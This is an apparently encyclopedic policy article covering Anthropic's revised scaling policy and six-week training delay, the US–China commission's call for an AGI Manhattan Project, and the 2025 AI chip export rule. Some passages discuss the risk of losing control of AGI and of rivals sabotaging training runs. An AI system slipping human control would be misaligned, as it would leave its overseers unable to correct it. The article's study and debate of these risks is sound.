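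Most of this evidence consists of private conversations that nobody else can check, but *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces one public exchange. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence in bold type, and called such criticism lazy. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had only been describing the text as it stood and had not promised that it would never change. His reply fits that narrower meaning, but the critic had asked what Anthropic would really do, and Hubinger did not indicate that the company might remove the conditions before they applied.

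Hubinger also argues that the case for these policies always depended on turning them into regulation, and his 2023 essay supports this. He now thinks such regulation is extremely unlikely, advises people to put less faith in the original plan, and says that version 3.0 relies on transparency instead. California, New York and the EU have turned part of the idea into law, but Karnofsky observes that no government has come close to requiring a pause or particular ambitious safeguards.

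Habryka and Mowshowitz both think Anthropic was right to abandon the rule but wrong to have made the promise. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says a company that breaks its promises should still be held accountable. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance rather than rewriting the policy just before a release. But he writes that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He compares the broken promise to an earlier case in which people, including him, believed Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He says the company knew people were making career decisions based on that belief and never corrected them.

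He thinks Anthropic now offers "no commitments, only statements of intent", and outsiders must decide whether to trust its leaders. He promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom he quotes, admitted that the company had misjudged how policy would develop, but wrote that its new commitments, which include more transparency that outsiders could verify, still carried some weight.

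Habryka also argued that the AI safety community had put most of its money and talent into tests to supply the "if" of if-then commitments and company policies to supply the "then", and that both had failed. A METR staff member replied in the comments under Karnofsky's post that the group's purpose is to keep finding out how dangerous current and near-future systems are, so that a catastrophe does not take the world by surprise. The staff member said METR would try to "explain not persuade". This work remains useful without if-then commitments, but it leaves others to decide what should follow from a bad result.

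Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also welcome reports that cover models the company uses only internally. But they think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so no longer means visibly breaking its word. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

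Their most practical criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more without promising to pause. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required board approval for every release above a certain level of capability. They also think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if nothing else can solve the problem of competition.

### The delay of November 2026

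By the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly arguing for a slower pace. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he published a first essay in September. He proposed giving independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, having industry and democratic governments jointly govern the pace of AI, and seeking an agreement on AI safety with China while keeping export controls.

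Amodei published the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that companies now need to slow down enough to develop it safely. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next one.

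Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

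The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much this would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is much shorter than the six-week delay because research continues during that time. Anthropic's other experiment, waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research, would have a larger effect if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress the group expects. The group's model projects that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

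These estimates measure only lost time. Anthropic said the delay was for improving the security of its weights and the alignment of its next model, and six weeks of such work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. Outsiders cannot easily check how the company uses the time. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs and would use its computers for later stages of training instead. Another thought an employee would expose such a deception, and a third noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

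The delay gives Karnofsky's side some support. Critics feared that Anthropic would never hold back without a rule, but within a year it did, before any threshold required it. Anthropic could also choose the delay's length and purpose, whereas the old policy might have required a delay of years. OpenAI still had a written threshold, and its pause in August lasted two weeks, so a formal rule does not guarantee a longer pause.

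But the delay also weakens the argument that Anthropic could not slow down unless its competitors did too. It held back a model to improve the security of its weights without waiting for them to do the same, which is much of what it had promised in 2023, though this does not show that it could sustain a pause of several years. The delay suggests that Anthropic had an option between an open-ended promise to stop and no promise at all. For example, it could have committed to delay any major training run by a fixed number of weeks if its security fell short of a published standard.

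With such a rule, outsiders would also have known when the delay should end. Amodei's announcement says training will resume in January but sets no security or alignment test that must be passed first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still considers the standard Anthropic is setting for the industry "woefully inadequate". It is debatable whether six weeks counts as the extended, costly pause that would make him admit he was wrong, partly because Anthropic had not finished the pause when he wrote.

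One of the three reasons for dropping the rule had also weakened by then. In February, Anthropic complained that safety had made little progress in Washington. In November, Amodei could cite a White House accord that recommended independent evaluators across the industry, and a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. If governments later require the safeguards that Anthropic now only recommends, competition will no longer be a good reason for Anthropic to leave them out of its own policy.

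## The US–China commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an official US body, advised Congress to fund a programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

### An advisory body and its first recommendation

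Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members, who report once a year. The commission can only make recommendations, but the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that it is well respected in Washington. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes its reputation for a hard line on China in *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*.

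The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists the AGI programme first among its 32 recommendations, ahead of proposals on cheap online imports and export controls. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which runs to nearly 800 pages. Their vote shows that none of them disliked the AGI proposal enough to oppose the whole report, but it does not show how closely each member had examined the proposal.

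The commission wanted "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress would also tell the Secretary of Defense to give AI-related items a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels for defence orders. The Defense Production Act authorizes these ratings, and President Biden had invoked the same law in his order to require reports from AI developers.

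Suppose Nvidia can deliver 100,000 chips in a quarter and a cloud company has ordered all of them. If the programme then places a DX-rated order for 60,000, Nvidia must fill that order first, and the cloud company gets the remaining 40,000. Ball explained that the rating would put the government first in line for chips, electrical transformers, training data and even finished AI models, though it would not let the government seize private property. He thought this came close to letting the government command any resource it considered necessary, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

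The commission named no budget, deadline or responsible agency, and did not say who would control the finished system. Its definition of AGI is also inconsistent. It describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in all cognitive domains, then says they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of the definition but not the second. Congress would have to choose between these standards before funding the project, because a contract has to specify what the contractor must deliver.

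### The evidence in the report

The recommendation appears on page 171 of the report, at the front of its technology chapter, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The chapter's section on AI, from page 180 to page 206, never mentions AGI. It describes a broad industrial and military effort in which China mostly trails:

- In chips, the commission cites an estimate that Chinese firms are about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips.
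- In cloud computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 67 percent of the world market, and the three largest Chinese providers have about 8 percent.
- In AI models, industry insiders told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April that the gap was at least two years.
- In 2022, 57 percent of the top 2 percent of AI researchers worked in the United States and 12 percent in China.

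By other measures, the American lead seemed to be shrinking. China's share of those top researchers had been below 3 percent in 2019. By June 2024, some analysts thought two Chinese models had reached GPT-4's level on certain measures. China had also made an estimated $150 billion or more in state-led investments in semiconductors since 2014. The commission thus gives good evidence that China wants to catch up in AI, but not of what kind of AI its government is trying to build.

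The official Chinese plans in the chapter are about industry and everyday use. A 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, and the "AI+" initiative of 2024 aims to integrate digital technology into the rest of the economy. The military evidence also concerns practical uses. Of 119 sampled AI-related contracts that China's armed forces awarded in 2020, 38 percent were for autonomous vehicles and 17 percent for intelligence and surveillance. The commission warns that this sample is small and predates ChatGPT.

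The chapter also draws on a hearing held on 1 February 2024. The USCC published the transcript as *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). The hearing's three panels covered Chinese technology products in the United States, military uses of AI and quantum technology, and commercial applications. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing, said in his opening statement that "technology dominance should be our north star" and that parity with China would mean the West was losing.

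The witnesses were more measured. In his written testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), Jacob Stokes of the think tank CNAS said that most changes from military AI in the near and middle term would be "incremental and narrow", but that later ones could be revolutionary and that Chinese secrecy might one day lead to a strategic surprise. When Helberg asked how the United States should respond, Stokes proposed improving American capabilities, slowing China's most dangerous applications, and shaping international rules, in some cases together with China. The AGI programme would serve only the first of those aims.

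Better evidence was publicly available. Hannas (2023) testified to a House subcommittee about China's progress towards AGI fourteen months before the report, in *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In July 2024 the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek told an interviewer that the company's goal was AGI. None of this proves that the state had a crash programme, but it would have given Congress evidence to consider.

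The commissioners may also have had evidence that they left out of the public report. They received classified briefings, and they can put findings from these in a classified annex that is available to members of Congress but not to the public.

The report leaves out the costs and risks of its proposal, and secrecy cannot explain the omission. The chapter does not estimate the price, and it does not discuss losing control of AGI or how China might react. It reports that experts in both countries fear AI could speed up a military crisis by encouraging hasty decisions, but the commission never applies this warning to the race it recommends. The commission also does not compare the programme with the report's other measures, such as better enforcement of export controls or closing the gap that lets Chinese firms rent restricted chips through the cloud.

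### The idea in "Situational Awareness"

Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published the best-known argument for a government AGI project, an essay series called *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). It begins with his estimate that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing roughly threefold a year. Together, these would produce about a tenfold gain each year and a 10,000-fold gain in four years, not counting improvements that turn chatbots into agents able to work independently. On this basis, he thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible.

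Aschenbrenner argued that AGI could automate AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less, leading to systems far more capable than people. Whoever had such systems would gain a decisive military advantage. Start-ups could not protect them from foreign spies, so he expected the US government to step in by 2027 or 2028. He imagined a joint venture between the government, cloud providers and AI laboratories, perhaps arranged through defence contracts. He presented this partly as a forecast, but he also thought it was necessary.

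Each step can fail separately. If progress slows, or if automated researchers run short of computing power for their experiments, there may be no sudden jump and no decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner also disclosed that he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gave him a financial stake in the subject.

Aschenbrenner's case was still much fuller than the commission's. He wanted laboratories to tighten security immediately, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model. He also valued a long lead for safety, since a two-year lead, unlike a two-month one, leaves time to make systems controllable. The commission's recommendation contains neither point. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would make an all-out effort once its leaders understood what AGI meant. Helberg described that effort as already under way, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards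 AGI" (Martina and Tong 2024).

The evidence that the essays influenced the commission is circumstantial. The timing fits, and both proposals rely on contracts with AI and cloud companies. Ball mentions Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI would need enormous data centres, but does not name him as the source of the recommendation. Commissioner Michael Kuiken later said that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues, and he did not credit anyone else in the published interview. Others had also made the comparison before June 2024. The economist Samuel Hammond, for instance, called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in Politico in May 2023. Kuiken may well have read *Situational Awareness*, as many people in Washington did, but no public evidence proves that he took the idea from it.

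### Factual errors and unanswered questions

The journalist Garrison Lovely responded on the day of publication in Obsolete, with *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He mainly argued that the report contained nothing to support Helberg's statement to Reuters, and that far more people would read the statement than the report. He did not deny that China was racing, but asked why the commission, if it had solid evidence, had left it out.

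Lovely also tried to show what China did want, with mixed success. He noted that the 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. At the exchange rate the commission used, that is about $138 billion, less than the $155 billion that one market forecast predicted for China anyway. This looks like an ordinary industrial target, but a plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted after ChatGPT. His more recent evidence was a party document from July 2024, which the China specialist Matt Sheehan read as the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. Lovely warned, however, that governments have reasons to exaggerate their willingness to cooperate.

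He also found several factual errors. The commission refers to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed, calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and writes that generative models "transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code". A footnote in the chapter also wrongly describes a floating-point operation as a way of representing very large numbers more precisely. Lovely himself mistakenly wrote that the whole report has 344 endnotes, when the technology chapter alone has more than 600. The commission's mistakes suggest that nobody with technical knowledge checked the AI section closely, which matters because the first recommendation concerns the most ambitious goal in the field, but they do not settle whether a race is wise.

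Ball suspected that somebody had inserted the recommendation as a test of public reaction. The wording did not match the rest of the report, and he found the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" nowhere else in it. Ball and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, both quoted a version in which AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds. The posted report has "surpass", so the commission probably corrected the text around the time of release. Kuiken's account of proposing the idea fits Ball's suspicion that it came from a few commissioners, but does not show that they added it late.

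Ball spent most of his essay asking questions that he thought the commission should have answered, including whether AGI resembles a bomb at all. Armies depend on electricity and computers, yet nobody thinks of either as a weapon, and a Manhattan Project for electricity would make little sense. Many of the military uses in the chapter, such as target recognition and autonomous drones, probably do not need the large general models that an AGI programme would build.

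He also doubted that the United States would win a race run by governments. He quoted the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who thought that China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months and move its scattered chips there, but that it had not yet tried. A centralised American project might persuade China to try, and China has more experience building infrastructure by government order.

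Ball also doubted that the Defense Department would choose the right mix of data centres. Developers can train a model almost anywhere, but data centres that answer users' questions need to be near large cities. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, then two months old, spend much more of their compute on answering questions than earlier models did. He also asked whether the government would merge the leading laboratories, whether their foreign employees could take part, and whether the public would ever get to use the result.

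Progress since then has shown how hard it would have been to choose a technical approach. Reasoning models drove much of that progress in 2025, and OpenAI's pre-training improved faster again in 2026. A programme committed to one approach for several years would have needed a way to change course, which the recommendation did not provide.

### Whether rivals would allow it

In March 2025, the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that an AGI Manhattan Project would backfire. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, all of whom wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Weeks earlier, Wang had taken out a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war.

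They reasoned that a country close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would threaten every rival. If it kept control of the system, it might dominate the others, and if it lost control, everyone could die. Rivals would therefore have a strong motive to stop it. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power supplies, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres. The three called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A large government project would be especially exposed, because rivals could see the enormous site and would know its purpose.

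This argument requires Chinese leaders to detect the project, believe that it was near success, and think sabotage was worth the risk of war with a nuclear power. Progress in AI is gradual and partly hidden, so they might never see a clear moment to act. Developers can also spread their training over several sites. Nuclear deterrence has held partly because both sides could observe missiles and understood what they did, both of which are harder with AI.

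A private American company about to build superintelligence would also face a threat of sabotage, because China would have much the same reason to interfere as it would with a government programme. The commission's proposal adds an official statement of intent, since a programme "dedicated to racing" shows that the US government wants to get there first. That makes it harder for Chinese officials who favour caution to argue that there is no race.

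*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a set of alternatives, which the commission's report lacked. The United States would deter rivals from making their own bids for dominance, keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and compete by other means, such as making more chips at home.

### The case for being first

Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, defended the recommendation to Axios in February 2025, after DeepSeek's new R1 model had alarmed American investors and officials. Kuiken, who cited no proof of a Chinese AGI programme, said he had told his colleagues that China's progress could surprise them at any time and that they should not rely on intelligence agencies to warn them that it had pulled ahead. On this view, the United States should move first whatever China currently intends, because clear evidence may come too late.

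DeepSeek's R1 model gave his warning some support. The commission had cited estimates that China was one or two years behind, but R1 appeared in January 2025, only four months after o1, the OpenAI model it most resembled. If the commission had waited for certainty about China's abilities, its report would have been out of date by the time it was published.

Even so, a rival's surprising skill does not reveal its aims, and neither the skill nor the aims would show that a federal programme is the right answer. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, not a state crash programme. Kuiken's argument holds only if being first brings a large and lasting advantage, government money makes the United States more likely to be first, and these gains outweigh the danger of provoking China or rushing the work.

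An invented example shows how the aims can conflict. Suppose the United States would reach AGI 24 months before China without a programme. The programme brings the American date forward by six months, but China reacts by bringing its own forward by a year. The United States still gets there first, and sooner, but its lead shrinks to 18 months. That is a worse outcome for anyone who, like Aschenbrenner, values the lead because it leaves time for safety. But if China would have sped up by a year anyway, the lead would be only 12 months without the programme and 18 with it. The decision therefore depends on how China would respond, which the commission did not examine.

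When the interviewer asked the commissioners about the risk of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that the risks along the way would need discussion. His answer addresses who should own a controllable system, but not whether a race makes the system less controllable. Kuiken also described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme as contracts with industry. Companies did build and run much of the Manhattan Project, but the army commanded it in secret, and the commission never said how much of that military control and secrecy it wanted to copy.

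The essayist who writes as Gwern challenged this position in a comment on Lovely's article, and Lovely reprinted the comment in full. Gwern relied on the physicist Steve Hsu, a long-standing believer in Chinese technology who had just met investors, officials and researchers in China. According to Hsu, nobody there was racing, and people expected to copy any American breakthrough within a few years and make money by producing it more cheaply. Gwern agreed that the United States could probably win a race that China had not joined. But China would then know that AGI was possible and start its own emergency programme, perhaps a year behind. "What does winning look like?" Gwern asked. Preventing China from catching up might require sabotage or war, which American leaders would probably refuse, and otherwise the advantage might last only a year or so.

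Hsu's account is one visitor's impression from before R1, but Gwern's question arises even if China is racing. One possible answer, implied by Aschenbrenner's argument, is that a year with AGI would be enough to build a lead nobody could close. The commission would have needed to make that case, because its recommendation depends on the value of reaching AGI first.

### What Congress and the administration did

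Congress has not created the programme. In February 2025 Axios expected work on legislation to pick up after lawmakers finished the budget, but the main result on AGI was far smaller. The defence authorisation act that President Trump signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. The committee can recommend a crash programme later.

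One reason may be that companies were already spending the money. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, which would average $125 billion a year if it met its target. Aschenbrenner calculated that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of the US economy at their peaks, equivalent to around $100 billion a year in today's economy. The commission had not explained why private companies would invest too little without federal contracts, which made its proposal harder to defend.

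People from both sides of the argument joined the administration. Ball helped write the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which relied on private developers and proposed no AGI crash programme. Helberg took a senior economic post at the State Department. While on the commission, he had been a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company.

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The order compares the programme with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train models on that data, and use them to design and run experiments. The order gave it 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show an early version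 of the platform working on one of them.

| | The commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach AGI before China | Faster discoveries in science, energy and security |
| Main builders | AI, cloud and data-centre companies under contract | National laboratories, with companies as partners |
| Money | New multiyear funding from Congress | Funds that Congress makes available to the department |
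| Claim on supplies | Top defence priority for AI items | None |

The Genesis Mission overlaps with the commission's proposal in one respect, because better scientific models and larger federal computers could help somebody build AGI. But the mission could succeed completely without producing AGI. The order does not mention AGI or the commission, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright had been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project since early 2025, so the shared comparison is weak evidence that the recommendation had any influence. The mission also avoids the main objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because a rival has much less reason to sabotage a search for new materials than a bid for superintelligence.

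### The commission's next two reports

The commission's 2025 report no longer ranked AGI first. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported that the first of the ten priorities was now a new economic statecraft agency. According to the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the agency would bring together the offices that run export controls and sanctions, because China had systematically evaded both.

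Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that the commission later urged Congress to fund a large national initiative on quantum technology, with AI mentioned only alongside. The commission again argued that whoever led would gain lasting economic and military advantages. AGI was no longer its main request to Congress, but this change in priorities does not establish that the earlier advice was wrong.

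By the time the USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026, Schriver was the commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair, which gave the AGI project's two public defenders more influence than before. AGI does not appear in any of the report's ten chapter titles. One chapter is about China's use of data, and another is about its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model weights. Chapter titles are only a rough guide to recommendations, however, since the 2024 report had no chapter on AGI either and its first recommendation was about AGI.

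### Whether China is racing to AGI

The commission's researchers have since described a different kind of competition. *Two Loops* (2026), a USCC working paper from March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in its glossary, but its argument is about the use of AI in manufacturing. Chinese developers release open models, which manufacturers can run with relatively little computing power. Using the models across China's industry produces data that no foreign competitor has, and that data can improve the next systems. The researchers warn that the United States could limit China's training compute and still not prevent this advantage.

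Chinese policy supports the same conclusion. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, expanded the AI+ initiative and set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A government that expected AGI to be decisive within a few years would probably want large training runs, but would have less reason to set targets for ordinary use.

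Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are aiming for AGI or beyond. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Helberg's statement fairly describes these companies. There is still no public evidence of a Chinese state programme comparable to the one he wanted, although a secret one is possible.

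This difference affects what the United States should do. If China's leaders are secretly running a crash programme, an American one would at least have the right target, whatever its dangers. If Chinese companies are chasing AGI much as American companies are, Congress needs to ask what a federal project would add to the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors have already promised. And if China's main advantage comes from using good models in a huge number of factories, the United States could build AGI first, but its manufacturers might still lack the data and experience to use it as effectively as China's.

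## The 2025 rule on worldwide exports of AI chips

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with many exceptions. Through this rule, which became known as the AI Diffusion Framework, the Biden administration tried to control where in the world developers could build the largest AI systems. Four months later, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

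### Three groups of countries

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement to the rest of the world and divided countries into three groups, each treated differently.

- The top group was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten of the EU's 27 members. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
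- The bottom group was China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. The existing near-ban stayed in place.
- The middle group was everyone else. It included close partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, as Fortune (2025) reported.

For the middle group, BIS set limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

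| Buyer in a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, without a licence, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All licensed buyers in the country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | up to 100,000 |
| One approved national operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved national operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

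The approved operators were data-centre companies that passed a government review and met security standards. A company from the middle group could win approval for one country at a time. Companies from the top group, such as the big American cloud providers, could get a single approval to build anywhere outside the bottom group. These top-group companies could place no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the top group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

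The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the buyer was in the middle group. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less capable than the best open one. This second exemption would have automatically raised the threshold for control as open models improved. Neither Biden's executive order nor the EU AI Act has a threshold that rises automatically in this way. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet.

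### What the limits meant for Poland

Suppose a university in Warsaw had ordered 1,500 H100 chips in late 2025. Because the order was below 1,700 chips, it would not have needed a licence or counted against the national limit. If a Polish start-up had then ordered 30,000, BIS would have presumed in favour of a licence, and Poland would have had 20,000 chips left until the end of 2027. A second company's order for 30,000 would have exceeded the limit by 10,000.

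Poland would have had three ways to get more. Its government could have promised to protect the chips, which might have doubled the national limit. The second company could have applied to become an approved national operator, with a separate allowance of 100,000 chips by the end of 2025. Or it could have rented computing power from an American provider. A provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed up to 70,000 in Poland, but no more than 250,000 across all middle-group countries.

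The Diplomat (2025) objected that the rule limited most countries to a fraction of the computing power of one leading American company. The 50,000 H100s allowed could still complete 10^26 operations in about two months, if a single developer controlled them all and ran them at 40 percent of top speed. But if growth continued at the rate of recent years, the leading models had reached about 2.6 × 10^27 operations by the spring of 2026, which would have taken the same chips more than four years. The limit fits BIS's stated aim of letting these countries develop any model "short of the frontier".

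### Which parts had published analysis behind them

Researchers had written about all three main worries behind the rule before it was issued in January 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published options for controlling remote access to advanced chips through cloud computing in May 2023, and Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published their proposal on identifying cloud customers that October. Also in October 2023, researchers at CNAS published a report on preventing chip smuggling to China. Sastry and colleagues made their case about the concentrated supply of chips in February 2024.

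BIS cited none of these works. It mostly named the government's own documents, including an intelligence assessment from February 2024 and a Homeland Security report from that April. It attributed its claim that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries only to "credible open-source reporting". The influence of the think tanks is therefore an inference from similar ideas and dates. Harithas (2025), in a critique for the think tank CSIS, linked to the CSET work on cloud access and to CSIS research on smuggling, but those links don't show that officials had used either.

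The research supported some parts of the rule much better than others. If smugglers buy chips through third countries, a licence requirement that extends only to China's neighbours or partners will miss some of those chips. If Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, controlling shipments alone is not enough. BIS therefore required buyers in the top group to certify that they would get permission before renting outsiders enough computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The exemption for open models followed the July 2024 report by Commerce's telecommunications agency, which had found too little evidence to justify restricting them.

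The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published little support for the rule's numbers. It wrote that it had set the allowances for approved national operators about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need, after "an extensive analysis" that it did not publish. It gave no calculation for the 50,000-chip national limit or the 7, 25 and 50 percent rules. It listed two criteria for the top group of countries, safeguards against diversion and an industry likely to serve shared security interests, but gave no assessment of any country against them. It also did not estimate lost sales or how many buyers would switch to Chinese suppliers. The only burden it quantified was paperwork, about 800 extra submissions.

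BIS gave a practical reason for starting the control on weights at 10^26 operations. Copies of weaker models were already stored around the world, so requiring a licence for them would have achieved little. It also wrote that government experts agreed that models trained with that much compute would make dangerous activities significantly easier, but it cited no capability evaluation. It called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures, a caveat already familiar from earlier debates over compute thresholds.

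In December 2024, a month before the rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that the question of how widely to share advanced AI had received little public attention. BIS consulted other agencies for a year, but it issued the rule without first publishing a proposal for comment, as export control law allowed. It then accepted comments during the 120 days before companies had to comply.

### Supporters and opponents

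*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), a paper for RAND, gave the fullest public explanation of the rule a day after it appeared. It set out how the United States might keep its lead, manage security risks and spread the benefits of AI at the same time. Heim's central idea was that computing power gives Washington leverage. Foreign buyers want the chips, so the government can attach security conditions to them and favour providers from the top group, which would then build much of the world's AI infrastructure.

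That leverage depends on buyers having no good alternative. If a Polish or Indian company can get adequate chips from China, strict conditions will lead it to buy them there, and the United States will lose both the sale and the safeguards. If it cannot, it will probably accept the conditions. Almost every argument about the rule depended on whether buyers had an adequate alternative, and BIS had published no evidence on that question.

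CNAS (2025) endorsed the rule's security aims in April and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. It had reservations about the design because the rule was complex and foreign partners were worried, and it wanted any revision to match what the government could enforce.

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day of its release as a "regulatory morass" drafted in secret. According to Fortune (2025), however, Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had all lobbied against the rule beforehand, so the drafting was not entirely secret. Nvidia earned more from sales abroad than at home and had an obvious interest in the outcome. In its statement, it also argued on principle that American computing had prospered because the government did not dictate how companies sold mainstream computers.

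Oracle's objections were more detailed. In the post *America Last?*, Glueck (2025), an executive vice president at the company, called the limits "seemingly picked from thin air" and suggested that they might have come from RAND, CSET or the Center for American Progress. Glueck offered no evidence for that suggestion, but the limits did seem arbitrary from what the public could see. A draft leaked some weeks earlier had 20 allies in the top group. Switzerland and Poland were missing from the final list, and nobody had explained why.

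Glueck also calculated that a provider that placed the full 7 percent of its computing power in each of three middle-group countries would have 4 percent left for about 140 others, and concluded that most countries would receive nothing from providers with the worldwide approval. That does not follow, because a provider could install 1 percent in each of 25 countries, and different providers could choose different countries. A better objection was that the limits depended on how many chips a provider owned in total. A provider that added chips for video games in the United States could export more to Brazil, although the risk in Brazil would depend on the number of chips there.

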